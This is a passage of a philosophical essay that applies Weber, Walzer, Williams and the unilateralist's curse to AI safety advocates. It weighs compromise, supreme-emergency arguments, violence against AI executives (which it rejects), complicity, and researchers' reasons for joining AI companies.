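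Weber never says where that point is. He says that nobody can prescribe which ethic a person should follow, or when. Some readers, including the Weber scholar Hans Henrik Bruun, have found this confusing. Their confusion is understandable, because fanatics also say that they can do no other, and many of them mean it. Weber's listeners can judge the speaker by asking whether she has faced the consequences, but he gives them no way to judge her decision. Knoll defends him by arguing that no science or moral authority could settle a conflict between ultimate outlooks, so every politician has to choose for herself. This explains why Weber offers no rule, but it does not much help a minister who wonders whether she has reached that point or is just tired of compromising.

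### Disputes over what Weber meant

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on dirty hands, Coady finds the contrast between the two ethics too stark. Absolutists also care about results, because absolute prohibitions make up only part of their ethic. A minister who believes that torture is always wrong can still compare two housing policies by how many people each would house. Someone who rejects absolute prohibitions can also care about things other than results.

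Coady also thinks that Weber exaggerated how central violence is to politics, though he finds this understandable given when Weber wrote. The objection somewhat weakens Weber's argument against absolute principles, which relies heavily on violence. If most political work consists of budgets, appointments and persuasion, a politician could refuse to torture or kill anyone for a whole career and still do the job well. Weber also differs from Walzer, who came to think that leaders should dirty their hands only when their whole community is in danger of destruction. On Coady's reading, Weber thought an absolute ethic was inadequate to politics in general, even without an emergency.

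Scholars disagree about whether Weber's responsible politician is simply a consequentialist. Knoll thinks he is, and equates the ethic of conviction with deontology and the ethic of responsibility with consequentialism. He points out that Weber asks when and how far a good end can justify bad means, but never whether it can. Bruun finds in the lecture a "responsible ethic of conviction", and takes this to be Weber's true ethic for politicians. Knoll replies that the "Here I stand" passage only describes a rare clash between the two ethics within one person. Weber's vocabulary contributes to the disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on him, he used "responsibility" both for plain attention to results and for the combination of the two ethics, without clearly separating them.

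One difficulty with Knoll's reading is that consequentialists have a rule for when the end justifies the means, while Weber said that no ethics can supply one. Knoll could answer that consequentialists first need to know which results are good, and that Weber thought no science could tell them. But Weber also said that people who use violent means in politics endanger the salvation of their souls, even when they follow an ethic of responsibility, which is a strange thing to say if they have simply done the right thing. It sounds more like Walzer, and the encyclopedia's article on Weber makes the same connection. According to the article, Weber's ideal politician can never disown the guilt of having used force, however necessary the force was.

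In *Max Weber and the Ethos of Politics beyond Calculation*, Shalini Satkunanandan (2014) argues that Weber's responsible leader keeps calculation within limits. Her reading rejects the usual picture of a hard-headed leader who puts morality aside and calculates. She discusses three kinds of irresponsible politician in Weber's work: the moral absolutist, the bureaucrat, and the politician who wants power for its own sake. She argues that all three calculate when they should be thinking more openly about the world. It follows that a person who refuses to compromise need not be naive or reckless. In a later book, Satkunanandan still accepts a limited place for calculation in responsible politics.

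Pellizzoni (2018), in *Responsibility and ultimate ends in the age of the unforeseeable*, sets out the reasoning for calling the absolutist a calculator. On this argument, the absolutist believes that the world has a rational moral order, while the responsible person knows that it has none, so she cannot calculate her way through life and needs some principle to hold on to. Pellizzoni doubts that this is a fair use of "calculation", which for Weber meant weighing ends, means and side effects together, something an absolutist does not do. He seems right about the word, but Satkunanandan is still right that a firm refusal can be responsible, because Weber's mature politician refuses after thinking hard about the consequences.

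Pellizzoni thinks the two ethics differ in how they treat the unforeseeable. A responsible person answers for the results she could foresee, but when nobody can reliably estimate the results, a principle may be her best guide. He connects this with the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people can work out the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary so much that the danger looks more like Knight's uncertainty. Even if that favours acting on principle, it leaves open which principle to act on. A vow never to help build what nobody can control may lead one person to protest outside an AI company, while a vow never to leave the field to reckless people may lead another to work there.

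### A campaigner, an official and a researcher

Weber did not discuss AI in his lecture, so its lessons for AI safety advocates are inferences. Three hypothetical people all fear an AI catastrophe. A campaigner will support nothing less than a complete halt to the development of more advanced AI. An official backs a weak law that would require AI companies to publish their safety test results. A researcher works on safety at a frontier AI company.

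The campaigner, like the others, may be following an ethic of responsibility rather than an ethic of conviction if she opposes the weak law because of what she expects it to do. She may expect politicians to lose interest in a halt once they can tell voters that they have dealt with AI. The official expects the law to make the companies a little more careful and does not think it will affect the chance of a halt.

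Some made-up numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% without a halt and 1% with one, and that there is a 20% chance of a halt. The overall risk is then 8.2%. The weak law would reduce the risk without a halt from 10% to 9%. If a halt stays as likely as before, the law lowers the overall risk to 7.4%, and the official is right to back it. But if the law makes people complacent and the chance of a halt drops to 5%, the overall risk rises to 8.6%, and the campaigner is right to oppose it. The break-even point is a 10% chance of a halt. The official and the campaigner could agree about everything in Weber's lecture and still disagree about the law, because they disagree about how likely a halt would be after it passed, which neither of them can measure.

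The campaigner still has obligations under the ethic of responsibility. If she helps to defeat the law and no halt follows, the companies will carry on without even a duty to publish their tests, and she will have to answer for her part in that, even though the companies are also to blame. She also has to plan for people's usual failings and expect that some governments would cheat on a halt and that the public might lose interest. Because a legal halt would need inspectors, fines and perhaps prison sentences, she is asking the state to use force, even if she would never hurt anyone herself.

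She should also be able to say what evidence would change her mind about the law. If nothing could, she is in the same position as the syndicalist. Weber could have respected someone who refuses on principle to bargain over a danger to everyone's lives, but she would then have to admit that this is her reason and stop telling her supporters that refusing is the most effective strategy.

The official risks mistaking what is convenient for what is realistic. A weak law is easier to pass than a strong one, and he can take credit for it at the next election. He needs to ask whether the agency in charge will have enough staff to read the companies' reports, and whether the companies will write reports that satisfy the law but contain no useful information. He should also ask whether he will push for stronger rules once the law has passed. If he would vote for the law no matter how many exemptions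 the companies won, it is hard to say what cause he is serving.

The researcher is furthest from the people Weber had in mind, because she neither holds office nor tries to influence the state. She could be the one most likely to confuse the two ethics. If she says that her research is good and that what the company does with it is the company's business, she is repeating a version of the religious maxim Weber used to define the ethic of conviction, "The Christian does rightly and leaves the results with the Lord", though her version sounds practical. Carlsmith thinks he might be right to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good. His view avoids this mistake, provided that he counts whatever his own work adds to the harm.

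An honest account of the researcher's results would include the products her work makes easier to sell, the comfort regulators take from having people like her at the company, and the possibility that managers will release a model on time despite a worrying test. She may also count the harm a less careful replacement would fail to prevent, since that is a foreseeable result of leaving. If staying still looks better, she can stay and call herself responsible. She might later resign because the company ignored a test result she thought was very serious, even though she expected her replacement to be worse. She could not learn from Weber's lecture whether she was right to go, but she would meet his standard only if she had thought about the replacement before she went and accepted some responsibility for what happened next.

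## Does the size of the danger loosen ordinary moral limits?

Walzer, unlike Weber, came to think that politicians may use morally dangerous means only in a "supreme emergency", a danger so grave and so close that it may justify overriding the rights of the innocent. People who expect AI to kill everyone could easily believe they are in one. But leaders have often claimed necessity too early, including in some of Walzer's best examples.

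### The bombing of German cities

Walzer set out the idea in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). After France fell in 1940, Britain could attack Germany only with bombers. These could seldom hit anything smaller than a city, so the government bombed cities and deliberately killed civilians. Walzer holds, with some hesitation, that this was gravely immoral and that British leaders were right to do it while a Nazi victory was likely and they had no other way to prevent one. Walzer doesn't say when that period ended, but Coady, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts it at about the end of 1941. Walzer condemns the later raids on Germany and the American bombing of Japanese cities.

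In a supreme emergency, the danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Most wars do not qualify. When Germany invaded neutral Belgium in 1914, its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law, admitted that the invasion was wrong and promised to make amends. Walzer admires his frankness but rejects the plea of necessity, because Germany could have defended itself without crossing Belgium, and neither Germany's independence nor its people's lives depended on victory.

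Walzer is more sympathetic to Winston Churchill, who early in the Second World War wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to cut off Germany's iron ore. Churchill used the words "supreme emergency", and Walzer agrees that it was morally essential to defeat Nazism. But the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and the British still trusted their navy and hoped for a quick victory, so Walzer thinks they overrode Norway's rights when this was not yet a last resort. He also denies that Churchill could simply enlist the Norwegians in a struggle on their behalf. Neutral people who fail to see a danger, or selfishly ignore it, do not become a resource for those who do see it.

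In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", Walzer says that leaders may dirty their hands only when the continued existence of their community is at stake. That rules out the candidate's deal with the ward boss, and probably the torture of the rebel leader too. His reason is that a community passes a way of life from one generation to the next, and the purpose of leaders is to protect it.

Coady objects that Walzer conflates the lives of a community's members with its way of life. A foreign occupation may destroy much of a way of life, but people have often survived occupations, adapted and even flourished to some extent. It is far from obvious that avoiding occupation could justify slaughtering innocent people. Finlay (2023), in *Political Violence*, finds another possible reading of Walzer, in which a supreme emergency threatens morality itself, or at least the community that keeps a certain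 morality alive. Finlay considers this reading more distinctive and perhaps more plausible. Walzer recognised its awkward consequence, that people who defend morality by monstrous means also put it at risk.

### Is AI catastrophe a supreme emergency?

Human extinction is grave enough on any of these readings. Walzer names the destruction of humanity as the only loss greater than the death of a community. A permanent loss of control is harder to classify. If AI systems ran the world and kept people alive in tolerable conditions, their rule would resemble a foreign occupation that nobody could end, and Coady's objection would have some force.

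The fear is often sincere. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a researcher who had just left Anthropic said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. This is good evidence of what some experts believe, but sincere beliefs can be wrong. Churchill and the British cabinet were also sincere about Norway's iron ore, and they greatly overestimated the effect of cutting it off.

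AI also differs from Nazi Germany in that the people responsible for the danger do not want to hurt anyone. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, asks whether Walzer's doctrine covers such threats. He imagines poor farmers who do not know that their pigs and ducks are incubating a deadly flu. The only way to save everyone else is to isolate the farmers or force them to take drugs that sometimes kill. Sandin thinks the doctrine can be extended to this case but doubts that it is defensible at all, because a leader could use it to justify saving a small community through an act that killed far more people elsewhere, as long as the deaths were scattered enough that no other community died out.

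That objection has less force against someone trying to prevent extinction, because every community is in danger. But Walzer's only limit on action in a supreme emergency is that it must not cause an even worse disaster, and hardly anything is worse than extinction. AI engineers know more about the danger than Sandin's farmers do, so they bear more responsibility for it, but their families, neighbours and office cleaners don't share that added responsibility. If AI catastrophe is a supreme emergency, Walzer's limit gives these people almost no protection, which is a strong reason to be strict about the other conditions.

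Imminence is the condition AI meets least clearly. Britain in 1940 could see the German army across the Channel. METR's review in November 2026 agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and the systems that advocates fear most may not exist yet. An advocate can reply that a danger is imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. Suppose a kidnapper plans to kill his captive on Friday but will leave the door unlocked only on Tuesday. She may hit him and run on Tuesday, even though he doesn't plan to kill her until Friday. Likewise, if AI systems begin to design their successors without human help, people may lose the power to stop them well before anyone dies. This seems right, but the captive also has to know that the door will be locked on Wednesday, and nobody knows when the last chance to stop dangerous AI systems will pass.

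A drastic act should also be a last resort, and at the end of 2026 other options remained. According to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of the two companies, both called for a slowdown in September. OpenAI had paused its most advanced training, and the four nonprofits' lawsuit was only weeks old. These efforts may all fail. An advocate does not have to try every possible petition and lawsuit before concluding that they will fail, since she could always file another. But she can hardly say that lawful pressure has failed when the companies' leaders have begun to ask for some of what she wants.

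The philosopher Brian Orend, whose work Sandin examines, adds that emergency measures need a reasonable probability of success, and that people should announce what they intend to do and ask the international community for help. Orend calls these rules prudent rather than moral, because he thinks a supreme emergency leaves people with no morally permissible option. Sandin disagrees. If a doubtful drug were the only hope of stopping the flu, purely prudent people would force it on the farmers however slim the chance. The reason not to is moral, since nobody may impose great risks on others for a tiny gain in their own safety. The rule about announcements is also hard to defend as prudence, since the farmers might be warned and flee. It is easier to defend as a moral rule, because people who act in secret can avoid hearing why others think they are wrong.

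### A one-in-a-million chance

An advocate might accept all this but answer that even a tiny chance of success is enough when the stakes are so high. Suppose an act would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the act would save 8,200 lives in expectation, meaning the average number it would save if the same situation came up many times. A consequentialist could justify a great deal of wrongdoing for that, even killing someone, because the expected net gain would still be 8,199 lives.

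This assumes she knows that the act will help. Drastic acts can also backfire, and Sandin points out that people are worse at judging consequences in an emergency than at other times. Suppose there is a 50.5% chance that the act cuts the risk by one in a million and a 49.5% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount:

8,200 × (0.505 − 0.495) = 82

The expected gain falls from 8,200 lives to 82. If she has overestimated her chance of helping by one percentage point, the act has an expected loss of 82 lives. Nobody can predict the political effects of a drastic act with that precision.

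The figure of 82 lives also doesn't include the harm from lost trust. Suppose people learn what she did, and some legislators stop listening to anyone who warns about AI. If that raises the risk of extinction by just one in a hundred million, the expected loss is 82 lives, which cancels the gain.

Some philosophers would also count people who may be born later. Nick Bostrom estimated that Earth could support at least 10,000 trillion future lives. Cutting the risk by one in a million would then be worth 10 billion lives, and even the act that is barely more likely to help than to harm would be worth 100 million. But these numbers make the possible harm larger too, and she still can't tell from them whether the act will help. Any ordinary wrong, even a murder, also looks negligible next to 100 million expected lives. Decision theorists call this problem fanaticism, and many take it as a sign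 that something is wrong with the theory, though they disagree about how to fix it.

Threshold deontologists seem better protected, but they have to say which harm must exceed the threshold. If they count the whole catastrophe, 8.2 billion deaths will exceed any threshold, and a campaigner could forge signatures on a petition simply because it was about extinction. The prohibitions would disappear for the people who are most afraid. It makes more sense to count only the harm the act itself can be expected to prevent. A threshold of 1,000 lives would then permit the act that is sure to help but not the doubtful one.

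The threshold looks arbitrary, as Sandin notes, since it is hard to say why it should be 1,000 lives and not 900. A threshold deontologist can reply that many real boundaries are vague. A more troubling problem is that a hundred doubtful acts worth 82 lives each all fall below the threshold, but together they are worth 8,200. The threshold deontologist would need to explain why someone may do all of them as a single plan but none of them separately.

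She could avoid much of this by also requiring, as Orend does, that the act be reasonably likely to work. An act that cuts the risk by one in a million will almost certainly make no difference, so it would fail this requirement even if it could not backfire. The requirement would be absurd for harmless acts such as voting, which is worth doing although one vote rarely decides anything, but it is much more reasonable for acts that wrong someone, because the victim is harmed whether or not the act does any good.

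### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, was unusually willing to stake everything on a small advantage. As a student he had met William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. MacAskill encouraged him to earn a fortune and give it away. FTX's charitable fund paid for work on AI safety, and Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic. In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them because Alameda had taken billions of dollars of their money. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

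Earlier in 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. With a few caveats, Bankman-Fried said he would take it, and he defended taking it repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2%. After ten rounds, the expected value is up by about 22%, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840.

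Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, gave the most direct evidence about Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fit into that framework. If so, he rejected even Hare's utilitarian reasons for keeping such rules.

It is still unclear whether Bankman-Fried's philosophy caused the fraud. Ellison gave her account while cooperating with prosecutors and hoping for a lighter sentence, although it fits what he told Cowen. Bankman-Fried denied that he had meant to steal, so he never offered a moral argument for stealing. In ambiguous messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper days after the collapse, he seemed to agree that his talk about ethics had been largely a front. Many people who had never read moral philosophy have also used customers' money to cover losses.

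MacAskill said at the time that effective altruists had long stressed honesty and respect for ordinary moral constraints, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had not listened. Two months before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had warned that trying to maximise a single good is dangerous without a great deal of moderation. These statements are fair evidence that the movement did not teach fraud, but weaker evidence that it was good at preventing fraud. *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried years earlier.

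A careful utilitarian would probably have condemned the fraud too, since exposure was likely and would damage every cause he supported. His conduct is therefore a reason to worry about people who hold utilitarianism without its usual safeguards, but it does not refute the theory. Someone who treats the rule against stealing as a mere convention, and who will also bet everything on a 51% chance, has given up two of the usual restraints against fraud.

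Bankman-Fried did not have dirty hands in Walzer's sense either. He wronged his customers, but no community faced destruction, and the judge said he had never shown remorse. The people running the bankruptcy later recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth when FTX failed, partly by selling its stake in Anthropic. The judge compared him to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and wins, and gave him no credit for the recovery.

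### Ten groups and one drastic act

Even if every advocate reasons more carefully than Bankman-Fried did, drastic acts will happen too often when anyone can take them alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine people who all want what is best for everyone but who make random errors when estimating an act's value. If any one of them can act alone, the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable estimate, and that person is likely to be wrong.

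Suppose ten groups are considering a drastic act that would in fact do harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one group acts is therefore about 65%, even though each group has a 90% chance of judging correctly.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend more caution as the number of people who could act grows. In one version of their model, the true value of the act and each person's error in estimating it both vary around zero by a typical amount of 1. A person deciding alone should act if her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, the threshold rises to 1.

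Bostrom and his colleagues give an example that is uncomfortably close to the history of AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war came he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and, according to the paper, triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. The founders of a frontier AI company who fear what a careless rival will do are in a similar position. The unilateralist's curse applies to them as much as to saboteurs, since the most optimistic builder may be the one who goes ahead.

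Advocates read the same essays and talk to the same people, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If all ten groups always judged alike, the chance of a wrongful act would fall from 65%, the figure for independent errors, to 10%, but all ten would make the mistake together, leaving nobody in the movement to object. An advocate in a close-knit group should therefore also consult people who do not share its assumptions.

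Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before anyone acts, or discount their own estimates because the person who acts is likely to be the most optimistic. They can also defer to laws or a vote even when they still disagree, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". An advocate who cannot safely consult others can imagine the vote and act only if she expects to win it. If three people could carry out an act that would affect millions, it may be wrong to give only those three a vote.

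The best objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and his colleagues admit that their principle might not have improved history overall, and the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. But they also argue that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. Ellsberg also gave people information and left them to decide what to do about the war, whereas an attacker takes the decision out of his victims' hands.

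### Violence

Walzer was much less willing to excuse violence by private groups than by governments. Terrorists often say that they had no alternative, which he called a pretence. In his view, they have seldom tried a series of other options and seen each one fail, so their violence is a last resort only in their ideology, "just last for the sake of the excuse".

Coady finds this inconsistent, because Walzer does not show the same suspicion when governments plead necessity. Walzer later conceded that terrorism might be justified against genocidal oppression. Elsewhere he said only that it might be excusable, giving the imagined example of Jewish militants attacking German civilians in the 1940s. Even then, the attacks would have to be likely to stop the murder of the Jews, which he thought highly unlikely. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer's doctrine as narrow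 and consistent, though morally troubling.

Some of the suspicion of private groups is reasonable even if Coady is right about Walzer. Governments lie about emergencies too, but they usually have advisers, opponents and courts that can challenge them, whereas a frightened person acting alone may have nobody. This difference also matters for AI proposals. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments enforcing an international ban should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. He was proposing that states enforce a public rule, and he has rejected violence by individuals. Critics called his statement dangerous, and such a bombing might risk a war.

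Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, considers whether one's enemies could invoke the same doctrine. In disputes about AI, they easily could. Someone who believes that advanced AI will cure cancer might regard every year of delay as millions of deaths, and a government that fears a rival's AI might regard campaigners for a halt as a threat to national survival. An advocate who claims an exemption from ordinary morality because of her forecast has to consider what these people could do to her if they claimed the same exemption.

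AI executives face a real threat of violence. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that in April 2026 a Texas man allegedly threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's house. Police found a manifesto that advocated killing AI executives and investors. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. At a hearing in July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and new details emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). It is too early to conclude that he reasoned his way to violence from a theory about AI.

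Killing an executive would be murder, and it would be very unlikely to stop AI. The company would appoint a successor, and its rivals would carry on. Finlay argues that violence gives those who use it a dominating power over many people they never meant to attack, and that it helps the unscrupulous. Ellis and colleagues found that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that executives were reconsidering how they talk about their products. If executives become less willing to speak openly about the dangers, campaigners will lose some of their best evidence.

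Advocacy groups had faced the problem before the attack on Altman's house. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it feared a threat from a co-founder of Stop AI, a group that holds sit-ins against AI companies. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. It cut ties with him, warned the police and the companies, and repeated its commitment to nonviolence. The group was right to warn the companies, though this was hard because it considers their work a threat to everyone's life.

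Groups can reject violence because it is wrong or because it would backfire, and most have both reasons. The second reason depends on a forecast, and a desperate member may forecast differently. Among thousands of frightened people, someone will always be the most optimistic about what an attack could achieve. A group that wants its rule to hold for that person has to teach that members may not reconsider it on their own, however bad the news about AI becomes.

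## May they compromise with AI companies and politicians?

Few AI safety advocates will consider violence, but nearly all have to deal with people whose work they think is dangerous. The Sartre play that gave Walzer the phrase "dirty hands" includes both political compromise and murder. Its Communist leader, Hoederer, wants his party to share power with liberals and fascists. Hugo, a younger comrade, kills him on the party's orders to keep its ideology pure. In *Beyond right and wrong*, Malkopoulou and Dhar (2023) argue that philosophers have wrongly treated bargaining with opponents and committing murder as a single problem ever since.

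### Settling, cooperating and doing wrong

"Compromise" can mean settling for less than one wants, cooperating with people one thinks are doing wrong, or doing wrong oneself. A campaigner who wants a ban on some kind of AI but accepts a reporting rule has settled for less. A researcher who takes a job at a company she considers reckless is cooperating with it. If she then signs a safety report she knows is false, she is doing wrong herself.

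Settling for less is rarely a case of dirty hands. The British philosopher Bernard Williams listed many things politicians do that he found at least morally disagreeable, including temporary alliances with distasteful people. Coady replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that many of these are not wrong at all, and that whether a deal is wrong depends on what it contains. Malkopoulou and Dhar similarly distinguish bargains in which a politician gives up some ideological consistency from acts that violate people's basic rights. They think it may be reasonable to expect a show of guilt from a politician who stretches the law for the common good, but less so from parties negotiating a budget.

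In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit defines a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation. He thinks people may give up a good deal of justice for peace, but should never make a rotten compromise, even for peace. One of his examples is the 1945 Yalta agreement under which Britain and the United States sent Soviet prisoners back to Stalin against their will.

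Margalit's definition would rule out helping a dictator build an AI system to terrorise his subjects, however much he offered to spend on safety research. But it does not cover the bargain that worries advocates most, which is accepting a law that lets companies carry on building dangerous AI. Such a law is not cruel or humiliating, even if the AI might one day kill everyone, so an advocate who thinks it is intolerable needs a different argument.

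### How much blame a helper bears

Cooperation is harder to judge than settling for less, because the person who cooperates may be helping someone else do wrong. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The getaway driver in a bank robbery is more than complicit, because he is one of the robbers. A friend who knowingly sells them a plan of the building is complicit. A neighbour who drinks with them is not, unless they go ahead because they know he will keep quiet.

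*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives their formula for blame:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is responsibility, or how freely and knowingly the helper acted. B is how bad the main wrong is. C is the size of the contribution, which depends on how essential it was, how close it was to the harm and whether anyone could have reversed it. S is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero, so the teller is not to blame.

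Suppose an AI company wrongly releases an unsafe model, and B is 100. An engineer who trained it might have a C of 0.5, and a safety researcher whose reassuring test results made the release easier might have a C of 0.05. If both acted freely and knowingly but neither shared the managers' purpose, the engineer's blame is 50 and the researcher's is 5. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure such things so exactly. But under the formula, the researcher does not escape blame by disliking the release. The good she does elsewhere in the company does not reduce the 5 either, though it may still justify her in staying. Lepora and Goodin think that helping a wrongdoer can be the lesser evil, but that it is more honest to call it an evil than to plead pure intentions.

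Jennifer Rubenstein's idea of "spattered hands" is a gentler judgment than "dirty hands". A safety researcher is in much the same position as the aid agencies Rubenstein describes if her company uses her work to win customers for a product she considers dangerous. Rubenstein would say her hands are spattered rather than dirty. Lepora and Goodin would add that she may still be complicit, and they seem right, because she can see what the company is doing with her work.

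All of this assumes that the company is doing something wrong. If building frontier AI is not wrong, nobody is complicit in building it.

### George the chemist

Williams gave the best-known example of a person deciding whether to take part in work he thinks is wrong. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagined George, a chemist in poor health who cannot find a job. His wife has to work to support the family, and their small children suffer for it. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue it with more zeal.

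A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would progress more slowly. Williams thought many people would doubt that this was right. He objected that under utilitarianism, George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. George has built his life around certain convictions, and he would have to put them aside as soon as somebody else's plans made that useful. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

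The obvious reply is that people who might die from the weapons have more at stake than George's integrity. This reply is strong if more people would die with the other chemist in the post. But George has only his colleague's word for that, and the colleague wants to fill the post.

A safety researcher has a better case for joining an AI company than George has for taking his job, because she can help by doing her work well. George can help only by being bad at his, since if he were brilliant at it he would do more harm than the man he replaced. An engineer who joins an AI company to make its models more powerful, on the grounds that someone less careful would otherwise do it, is much closer to George's position.

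### One researcher and a hundred

Some invented numbers help to test the replacement argument. Suppose an AI company offers a researcher a safety post, and measure everything in chances in a million of an AI catastrophe. In the post, her safety work would cut the risk by 5, but she would add 3 by making the company's products easier to sell and by reassuring regulators. Overall she would cut the risk by 2. A less careful rival in the same post would cut it by 2 and add 4, so he would raise it by 2. If she stays outside, she can cut the risk by 3 through work on policy. There are then three possible results:

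- If she takes the job, the risk falls by 2.
- If she refuses and the rival takes it, the risk falls by 1.
- If she refuses and the post stays empty, the risk falls by 3.

If only results matter, she should take the job when there is more than a 50% chance that the rival would otherwise fill it. Anyone who wants the job for other reasons, such as the salary, will be tempted to overestimate both that chance and the rival's carelessness.

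Suppose that a hundred such researchers have offers, that the company can find only 40 of the less careful rivals, and that the effects add up. If all hundred join, the risk falls by 200. If one refuses alone, a rival takes the job and the risk falls by only 199, so each researcher has a good reason to join. But if all hundred refuse, they cut the risk by 300 from outside while the 40 rivals add 80, so the risk falls by 220. The researchers can therefore each reason correctly about their own choice and still reduce the risk less than if they had all refused.

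A partial boycott could be worse than none, so it does not follow that each researcher should refuse. If 40 refuse, the company replaces all of them and the risk falls by only 160. The reduction does not get back to 200 until 80 have refused. A researcher who hopes to join a boycott therefore needs some reason to think that most of the others will too, and the best way to find out is to ask them.

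Carlsmith considers a similar argument about companies, that perhaps Anthropic should stop because it would want every company in its position to stop. He answers that some competitors have said they will continue whatever anyone else does, so they would not make the same choice as Anthropic. These competitors are like the 40 rivals, and how much a boycott can achieve depends on how many of them there are.

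### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

When Carlsmith explained in November 2025 why he was joining Anthropic, he agreed with much of what its critics say. He wrote that the technology Anthropic is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic could play an important role in human extinction, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person.

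He also thinks no company has an adequate safety plan for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He describes the most promising plan as either getting lucky or having weaker AI systems do an enormous amount of safety research in a hurry, under commercial and political pressure. He does not believe the medical and economic benefits currently justify the danger. The only justification he finds viable is that somebody else may build superintelligence anyway. George's colleague makes the same argument about the weapons.

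Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought he might be able to help most there, though he was not confident. As a philosopher, he was well suited to working on Claude's character. He had written about frontier AI from a distance for years and wanted to test his ideas in practice. But he is wary of any argument that depends on Anthropic sharing evidence of danger when doing so would seriously damage its business.

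He worried about several objections, including that an employee usually strengthens whatever a company is already doing, though he thinks good work can outweigh this. He also asks whether taking such a job might be wrong even if the results were good. His answer relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work at AI companies. This is his weakest answer, since most people would find it hard to conclude that their friends are doing something wrong.

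Another objection is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety. They may come to think alike, or hesitate to criticise the company. He agrees that this is a real problem and says he is adding to it anyway.

He took more care to protect his freedom to speak. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may write about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expects some informal pressure. To keep his views from drifting towards his colleagues', he plans to stay in touch with people who see AI differently, and he had published many of his main opinions before he joined. He wrote the essay partly so that people wouldn't take his joining as an endorsement of everything the company does.

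Money was a harder problem. A reader objected that someone whose judgement might count against releasing a model should not own shares that would lose value as a result. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but said he would accept the shares for now. His reasons included what he could give away, his own security and the possibility of having children, and he said some of them were not altruistic. He also worried that if safety staff were expected to give up their shares, good researchers might choose other jobs at the same companies. That is a fair point about hiring, but it doesn't make his own judgement more independent.

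Carlsmith says he will have a strong reason to leave Anthropic if he cannot do the public writing he wants to do. If he concludes that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and go, though he thinks he is more likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere. He can imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

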